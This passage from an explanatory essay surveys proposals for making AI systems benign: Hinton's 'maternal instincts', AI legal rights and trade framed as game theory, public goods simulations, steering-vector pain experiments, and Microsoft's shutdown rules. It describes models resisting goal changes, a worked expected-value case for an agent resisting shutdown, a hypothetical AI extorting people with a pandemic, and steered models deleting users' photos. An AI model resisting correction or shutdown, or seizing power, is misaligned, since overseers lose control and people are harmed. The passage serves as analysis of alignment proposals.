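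The disagreement is therefore mainly about what future models will learn from. If developers select only for results, nothing protects a model's kind character, and Byrnes's conclusion is plausible. If they also reject results that a model obtained by deceiving or harming people, a kind character is more likely to last, provided they can detect the deception. Byrnes has not shown that such checks must fail, nor have his opponents shown that they would keep working over the equivalent of centuries.

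### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in August 2025 that AI systems be given "maternal instincts" towards people. He expects intelligent agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and thinks people will fail to dominate systems much smarter than themselves. According to Harrison Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Hinton said that the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

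A very capable system might be able to remove such an instinct from its own code. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports Hinton's reply to this objection in October 2026. A mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Likewise, he argued, an AI system that cared about people would choose to keep caring, because it would see that they would be worse off if it stopped.

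This is a good argument, but it applies equally to a badly designed instinct. Suppose developers accidentally build a system that wants people to be calm rather than to live well. It would foresee that correcting the mistake would leave people less calm, so it would have a reason to resist. Hinton's proposal therefore requires developers to get the instinct right before the system is powerful enough to stop them from changing it.

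Harrison Dupré objects that the proposal relies on a doubtful idea of motherhood. Many women do not bond with their baby at once, and research suggests attachment often develops over time. Hinton himself mentioned that social pressure also leads mothers to care for their children. This is a stronger objection to the word "instinct" than to the proposal, because an AI system could also learn to care gradually. But it means developers can't simply copy a known mechanism. If mothers care partly because other people expect them to, an AI system more powerful than everyone around it would not face that pressure.

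The analogy also leaves out how much a mother decides for her baby. The baby's cry can get her out of bed, but she chooses what it eats and where it lives. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes a slide in which Hinton wrote that AI should want humans to realise their "full but rather limited potential". Adults may want more say in their lives than that suggests. Unlike a mother with a few children, an AI system would also have to choose between millions of people who want incompatible things.

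Hinton calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that it is still theoretical and that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first.

### Partiality and manipulation

Human empathy is a risky model for AI because it favours people who are close or similar. Each of Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read its partner's expressions from how its own expressions changed with hunger, which worked because all the agents expressed hunger in the same way. An AI system that used itself as a guide to human feelings could misread them badly. It might also understand other AI systems better than it understands people, and so care more about them. Claude models already give more to agents that share their name.

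Byrnes worries that an AI system might care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or might care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them that people needed. He would design the system to respond specifically to humans, and would rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals.

*In praise of empathic AI* is more hopeful. It argues that people tire of empathy and tend to avoid it, especially towards strangers and members of other groups, while AI seems to express it consistently and impartially. But it is easier for an AI system to express sympathy equally to everyone than to decide impartially who gets help. The article also warns that people who receive unconditional support from AI may become self-centred, so even an impartial system could harm them by being too accommodating.

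An agent that responds to distress also gives people a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose an agent can help only one of two people and chooses whoever seems to be suffering more. One has a need of 6 out of 10 and reports it honestly. The other has a need of 4 but claims 8, and gets the help. A baby's cry is fairly trustworthy because a baby can't plan a deception, but adults and other AI systems can. Simulated agents with fixed concern for a partner were easy to exploit for the same reason.

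Making the agent less caring would also hurt people who report their needs honestly. The agent would do better to check claims where it can and remember who has misled it. Yoshida and Man's results support keeping the ability to infer a partner's need separate from the tendency to be moved by it, because these were different parts of their agent. A designer could therefore improve the agent's inferences without making it care less.

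### Suleyman's objection to person-like AI

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues in an essay in Mint that developers should avoid making AI resemble a person at all, and that AI systems should remain without feelings or motives of their own. He mainly criticizes the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which encourages some human-like qualities and uncertainty about Claude's moral status. Suleyman fears that a system trained to think it might be conscious would expect rights and become harder to control. He asks what the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done if they had also thought of themselves as prisoners.

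He also argues that Anthropic's evidence is circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on ideas about its possible inner life, and people then take Claude's repetition of those ideas as a sign that it has one. This is a strong objection to treating a model's statements about its feelings as evidence. But it doesn't show that the training fails to make the model kinder, which people can judge from its behavior.

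Observer reports that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who helped write its constitution for Claude, wants models to become good at ethics and empathy, partly because they will increasingly deal with one another without human input. She says they may already have a "functional equivalence" to some emotions, and that it may be safer to be cautious than to rule out sentience.

Hinton goes further in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, saying that AI systems are already conscious and citing their ability to notice when researchers are testing them. Critics reply that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. Hinton's claim is therefore a weak answer to Suleyman, but the case for building concern into AI does not depend on it. The agents that shared food had a number that rose when their partner was hungry, and they did not need to be told that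 they were conscious or had rights.

Suleyman's objection applies most strongly to proposals for a vulnerable agent with a drive to preserve itself, which is close to what he fears, and to Byrnes's plan, which requires an agent that takes pride in its character. It applies less to giving an AI a plain weight on people's welfare, which requires neither self-preservation nor pride. Byrnes would see a danger in Suleyman's preferred alternative, since a system with no motives except the goals people set for it might pursue those goals ruthlessly. Suleyman's answer is to keep humans in control through a code of conduct, but Hinton expects that control to fail once AI is much more intelligent than people.

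## Proposals that rely on incentives, law or fear-like states

People trade with strangers they don't care about, because both sides gain and a court can punish fraud. Some writers think people and AI systems could live together on similar terms. An AI would then need only good reasons to stay peaceful, not the maternal instincts Hinton proposes or the social drives Byrnes proposes.

### Law and trade between agents with different aims

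Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, expects that AI agents able to plan far ahead and act independently will arrive soon, and that some will have aims their developers did not intend. Barnett argues that stopping such agents from gaining independence gives them a reason to deceive people or escape, and proposes granting them legal freedoms so that they can pursue their aims openly.

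In the discussion that followed, Barnett gave the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. For an AI with roughly human abilities, theft and fraud are poor ways to get paperclips, because the authorities might imprison it or switch it off, and it could then make none. If it may own property and trade, it can earn money and buy them. Barnett excludes from this argument agents whose ultimate goal is to steal or do harm, but thinks they are a small minority.

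Barnett also relies on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that different aims alone do not explain why rational opponents go to war. Suppose two sides dispute territory worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning it, and war takes 10 points from each. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 points from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. War breaks out when they cannot find such a division or trust each other to keep to it.

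### Giving both sides something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein work out which rights might make such a peace possible. They describe relations between people and a capable AI with unintended goals as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People can attack by, for example, shutting the AI down or retraining it, while the AI can attack by permanently taking away people's power to interfere. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by a thousand.

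Under current law an AI is its owner's property, so a company may replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, and it has good reason to. Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A right not to be deleted might seem to solve this. In the paper's model, people could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 points and people get 3,500. Both prefer this outcome, since the AI would get only 1,000 points by attacking and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

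However, this peace is possible only if there are more than 4,000 points to divide, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, there would be too few, even though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since the people who made the promise supply every point it receives. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they still have the advantage.

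Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without courts, a buyer who takes goods and refuses to pay gets 5 points and the seller gets 0. With courts, compensation and legal costs leave each of them with 2. Each side then scores higher by keeping the bargain than by breaking it, earning 3 points instead of 2 if the other side keeps it and 2 instead of 1 if the other side breaks it.

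A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. Peace would instead rest on very many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each trade leaves both sides better off, so the value of future trade can exceed what either could seize now. Companies already have these rights, and an AI could be granted them without anyone deciding whether it has feelings.

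### When an AI needs people less

How well this works depends on what the AI would lose if trade ended. GRIM's condition is that δ, the chance of another round, is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here P is what the AI gets in each round without human cooperation, whether people refuse to trade or the AI has made them unable to. With T = 5 and R = 3, the required δ rises with P as follows.

| AI's payoff without people (P) | Required δ | Average number of rounds at that δ |
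|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| More than 3 | None is high enough | – |

At first the AI's growing independence makes little difference, because most relationships last longer than three rounds. As the number of points the AI gets without people approaches 3, the threshold rises steeply. Above 3 points, the AI gains by attacking however long the relationship would have lasted. People who still get only 1 point without the AI would remain easy to deter, so only the AI could threaten the other side.

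Salib and Goldstein can reply that trade also makes peace more valuable. If trade raises R from 3 to 4, an AI with a P of 2.9 needs a δ of only 1/2.1, or about 0.48. But the threat fails again if the AI's payoff without people rises above 4, so the peace lasts only while people add to what the AI could get alone.

They limit their argument to AI of "moderate power", which people cannot reliably control and which cannot reliably overpower people. They also think people could remain useful to much more capable systems through comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or process 100 forms in an hour, while a person can produce 1 unit or process 10 forms. In the time the AI needs to process 10 forms, it could produce 10 units of research. If it gives the person 5 units to process the forms instead, it ends up with 5 more units than if it had processed them itself,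 and the person gets 5 units instead of 1.

The example assumes that the AI can't use the person's resources. If the land and energy that support the person could run another copy of the AI, the AI might gain far more than 5 units an hour by taking them. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people who keep their property, but not a reason to let them keep it.

### Obeying the law without caring about people

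Byrnes objects that incentives of this kind will not make an AI care about people if it doesn't already. He thinks such incentives might help keep the peace if at least some powerful AI systems do care. In his exchange with Barnett, he pointed out that an AI allowed to own property can make more paperclips than one that isn't, but one that also secretly starts a pandemic might make even more, since AI systems don't get sick.

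Suppose an AI would double its wealth by releasing a pandemic disease if nobody traced the release to it, but would lose everything if somebody did. With a 40 percent chance of being caught, it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so it goes ahead. Fearon's solution, a bargain that both sides prefer to conflict, might amount to extortion here. The AI could demand payment for not releasing the disease, and then demand more. Byrnes thinks most people rarely look for such plans because they strongly want to fit in with those around them, and he sees no reason to expect the same of AI.

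Barnett answered that people avoid cheating mainly because it usually fails. When it succeeds, it spreads until institutions change. For example, when students began using ChatGPT to do their schoolwork, schools had to consider supervised work. In this view, much of what looks like human decency consists of strategies that cultures developed by trial and error, and AI systems that face similar problems could learn them too. A pandemic would also be a bad plan in the near future, because the survivors would still control much of the physical world and could retaliate.

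For the more distant future, Barnett argued that AI systems would have little reason to harm people who no longer stood in their way, just as few people today have reason to fight hunter-gatherers. The comparison is weak, since many hunter-gatherers lost their land to settlers who wanted to farm it. Barnett argued more convincingly that AI systems might protect weaker agents because each system could one day be weaker than its successors. People have a similar reason to support norms that protect the elderly. But this would protect humans only if future AI systems saw the treatment of humans as a precedent for the treatment of older AI systems.

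Trial and error also works better for school cheating than for pandemics, because a society can correct its rules after a failure only if it survives. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest where a single undetected crime could do enormous harm. Barnett's answer is reasonable for ordinary fraud, since companies mostly pay their bills even though they have no feelings of their own.

Even if the arrangement worked, people might not like the result. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people lose, without violence, much of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making power.

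### AI agents in public goods games

Barnett, Salib and Goldstein ask what would make an AI cooperate. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, study whether AI agents can make people cooperate with one another. They simulated groups of five in which each member could contribute 1 point to a shared pool. The pool grew by a factor of r, and all five members shared it equally. Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, reports that the study later appeared in *npj Complexity*.

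In an all-human group, a contributor gets back r/5 of each point, so a player loses points by contributing unless r is at least 5. The researchers replaced some of each player's four neighbours with AI agents and tested three rules for the agents. Higher-scoring players became more common, while the agents' rule stayed fixed. The researchers ran each condition 100 times, for 10,000 generations per run, according to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*.

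Agents that always cooperated did not change the players' behaviour. If r is 3, for example, a player's own contribution returns only 0.6 points to them, however much the neighbours contribute. When players could set the agents' behaviour, they made the agents contribute and kept their own points, because each agent's contribution gave them 0.6 points and took nothing from them.

Only agents that imitated the player made a difference. If half the neighbours are imitators, a player who contributes brings in two more contributions, and the three together return 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points to the player. In general, if a share ρ of the neighbours are imitators, contributing pays when r(1 + 4ρ)/5 is at least 1, or

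r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

| Share of neighbours that are imitating agents | Lowest r at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

This is reciprocity again, but within a single round, which is possible because the agents know how likely the player is to cooperate. The agents also copy defection, so when half the neighbours imitate and r is 1.5, both players and agents keep their points. Agents that always cooperated would still contribute. Hintze and Adami assume that agents copy players perfectly, but real agents would often misjudge the people around them.

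Experiments with people give some support for the idea that an agent should not simply be generous. People often cooperate less with machines than with one another. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played social dilemma games with language-model agents that could talk to them first. Selfish and cooperative agents drew less cooperation than human partners, but "fair" agents, which sometimes broke their promises, drew about as much. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied groups of three people and one bot in a repeated public goods game, and found that cooperation depended on how members behaved rather than on whether one of them was an AI.

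### Whether AI needs a survival instinct

An AI that fears for its survival might be easier to deter, but it might also resist being switched off. The 2019 Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI need not have such a fear. Animals have survival instincts because evolution favoured those that stayed alive, and in primates intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others. AI did not evolve this way, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. The essay adds that intelligence and dominance do not always go together even in animals, since female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

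Intelligence does not produce an instinct to dominate, as the essay says, but an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any such instinct. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if somebody shuts it down first. If trying to prevent the shutdown deducts 1 point and works half the time, resisting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points on average. The agent would resist even if it valued only the task and not its own survival. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, so the essay's prediction that machines will stay under human command now looks overconfident.

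Language models also learn from the writing of people, who do have survival instincts. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) examined how 25 models represent pain and related states. They compared a model's internal activity on sentences about pain with its activity on sentences about fear, other bad feelings and neutral events. The average difference gave them a "pain direction", a pattern they could measure in the model's activity or add to it. They found directions for fear and sadness in a similar way.

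Threats to shut a model down raised its activity along the fear direction to 0.70 standard deviations above the average conversation, and along the pain direction to 0.23. Gaslighting and repeated rejection of the model's work had more effect on the pain direction. The models therefore represent shutdown somewhat as people represent a threat, though this doesn't show that they feel afraid or will act to avoid shutdown.

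### What an added pain-like state does

Tagliabue and colleagues then added the pain direction to three Qwen models while each chose between two buttons. They had first trained the models to stop denying that they have feelings, because the denials interfered with the task. The table shows how often the model with 32 billion parameters chose the first option when they added different directions at equal strength. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up the model.

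| Choice | Nothing added | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Carry out a harmful request, or decline | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |

The results in the revised paper suggest that the models do not hurt people to relieve their own pain, contrary to the headline of McRae (2026), *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away*. The model deleted the photos in 75 percent of trials when the button offered no relief, but in only 55 percent when it offered relief from the model's pain. When a button offered relief and harmed nobody, the model chose it less often with the pain direction (56 percent) than without it (86 percent).

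Models were 58 percentage points more likely to press the same button again if the first press had not removed the pain direction. This resembles relief-seeking, but the gap was almost as large (52 points) with a random direction, so the result showed only that the models' choices depended on whether something was still disturbing their activity.

The model did not seem to prefer harm either. When asked in separate trials which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times for 52 percent of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pain direction disrupts a model's usual avoidance of harm to itself and others. The model was not generally confused, since it answered factual questions as accurately as before.

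The harmful choices also required the researchers' intervention. In 140 conversations where users insulted, dismissed or gaslighted the model, the pain direction became active without intervention, but none of the model's 560 first choices was to delete the photos. The model might have chosen differently if the harmful option had been more tempting or less extreme.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) confirmed the main effect. With the pain direction added, the same 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photos instead of turning on a lamp in 80 to 83 percent of trials. When Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials with an added direction. A simple program that read the activity of this model and two smaller ones could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. Measuring a model's activity is therefore a better way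 to find out whether it is in such a state than asking it.

These experiments offer little support for restraining AI with artificial fear. With the fear direction added, the model was no more careful than without it, and it carried out the harmful request more often. A random direction had a similar effect, so the cause may be general disruption rather than fear. The added fear was also not tied to any punishment. To deter cheating, it would have to respond to the agent's thoughts, as Byrnes's Approval Reward does.

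### Rules that require AI to accept shutdown

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft of rules for the company's own models, requires them to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Neither the businesses that deploy the models nor their users can override this requirement (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026). If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task (Digital Trends, *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*). Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft. It asked for public comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

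The Indian Express article *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that models must treat any violation of the code as a failure. This would remove a model's reason to resist shutdown in order to finish a task, but only if training can enforce the rule. As with any sanction, developers would have to detect enough violations for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule.

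Designers could give a model points for accepting shutdown, but too many would give it an incentive to cause its own shutdown. If accepting shutdown earned 10 points and attempting a hard task earned an expected 7, the model would score higher by provoking people into switching it off. Ideally, it would have no incentive to cause or prevent shutdown, and would leave the decision to people.

But the threat of shutdown can't deter an agent that doesn't care whether people shut it down. Barnett's paperclip maker obeys the law partly because it would make no paperclips if the authorities switched it off. A model that followed Microsoft's rule would need some other reason to behave well, such as the rest of the code or the risk of losing something else it values.

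Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to act from a sense of security rather than fear. An agent that is not afraid of correction may have less reason to hide its mistakes. But a secure agent could still resist shutdown for the sake of its task, so it would still need a rule about accepting correction.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza worry in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that developers will be tempted to build AI with human-like minds that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators. If such an AI had interests, its willingness would not show that the sacrifice was fair, because its makers would have designed it to be willing. Microsoft avoids the objection by stating that its models are not conscious and rejecting the idea that they might deserve welfare or rights. The strength of that answer depends on the evidence that the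 models have no interests, and a model's cheerful agreement would not be such evidence.
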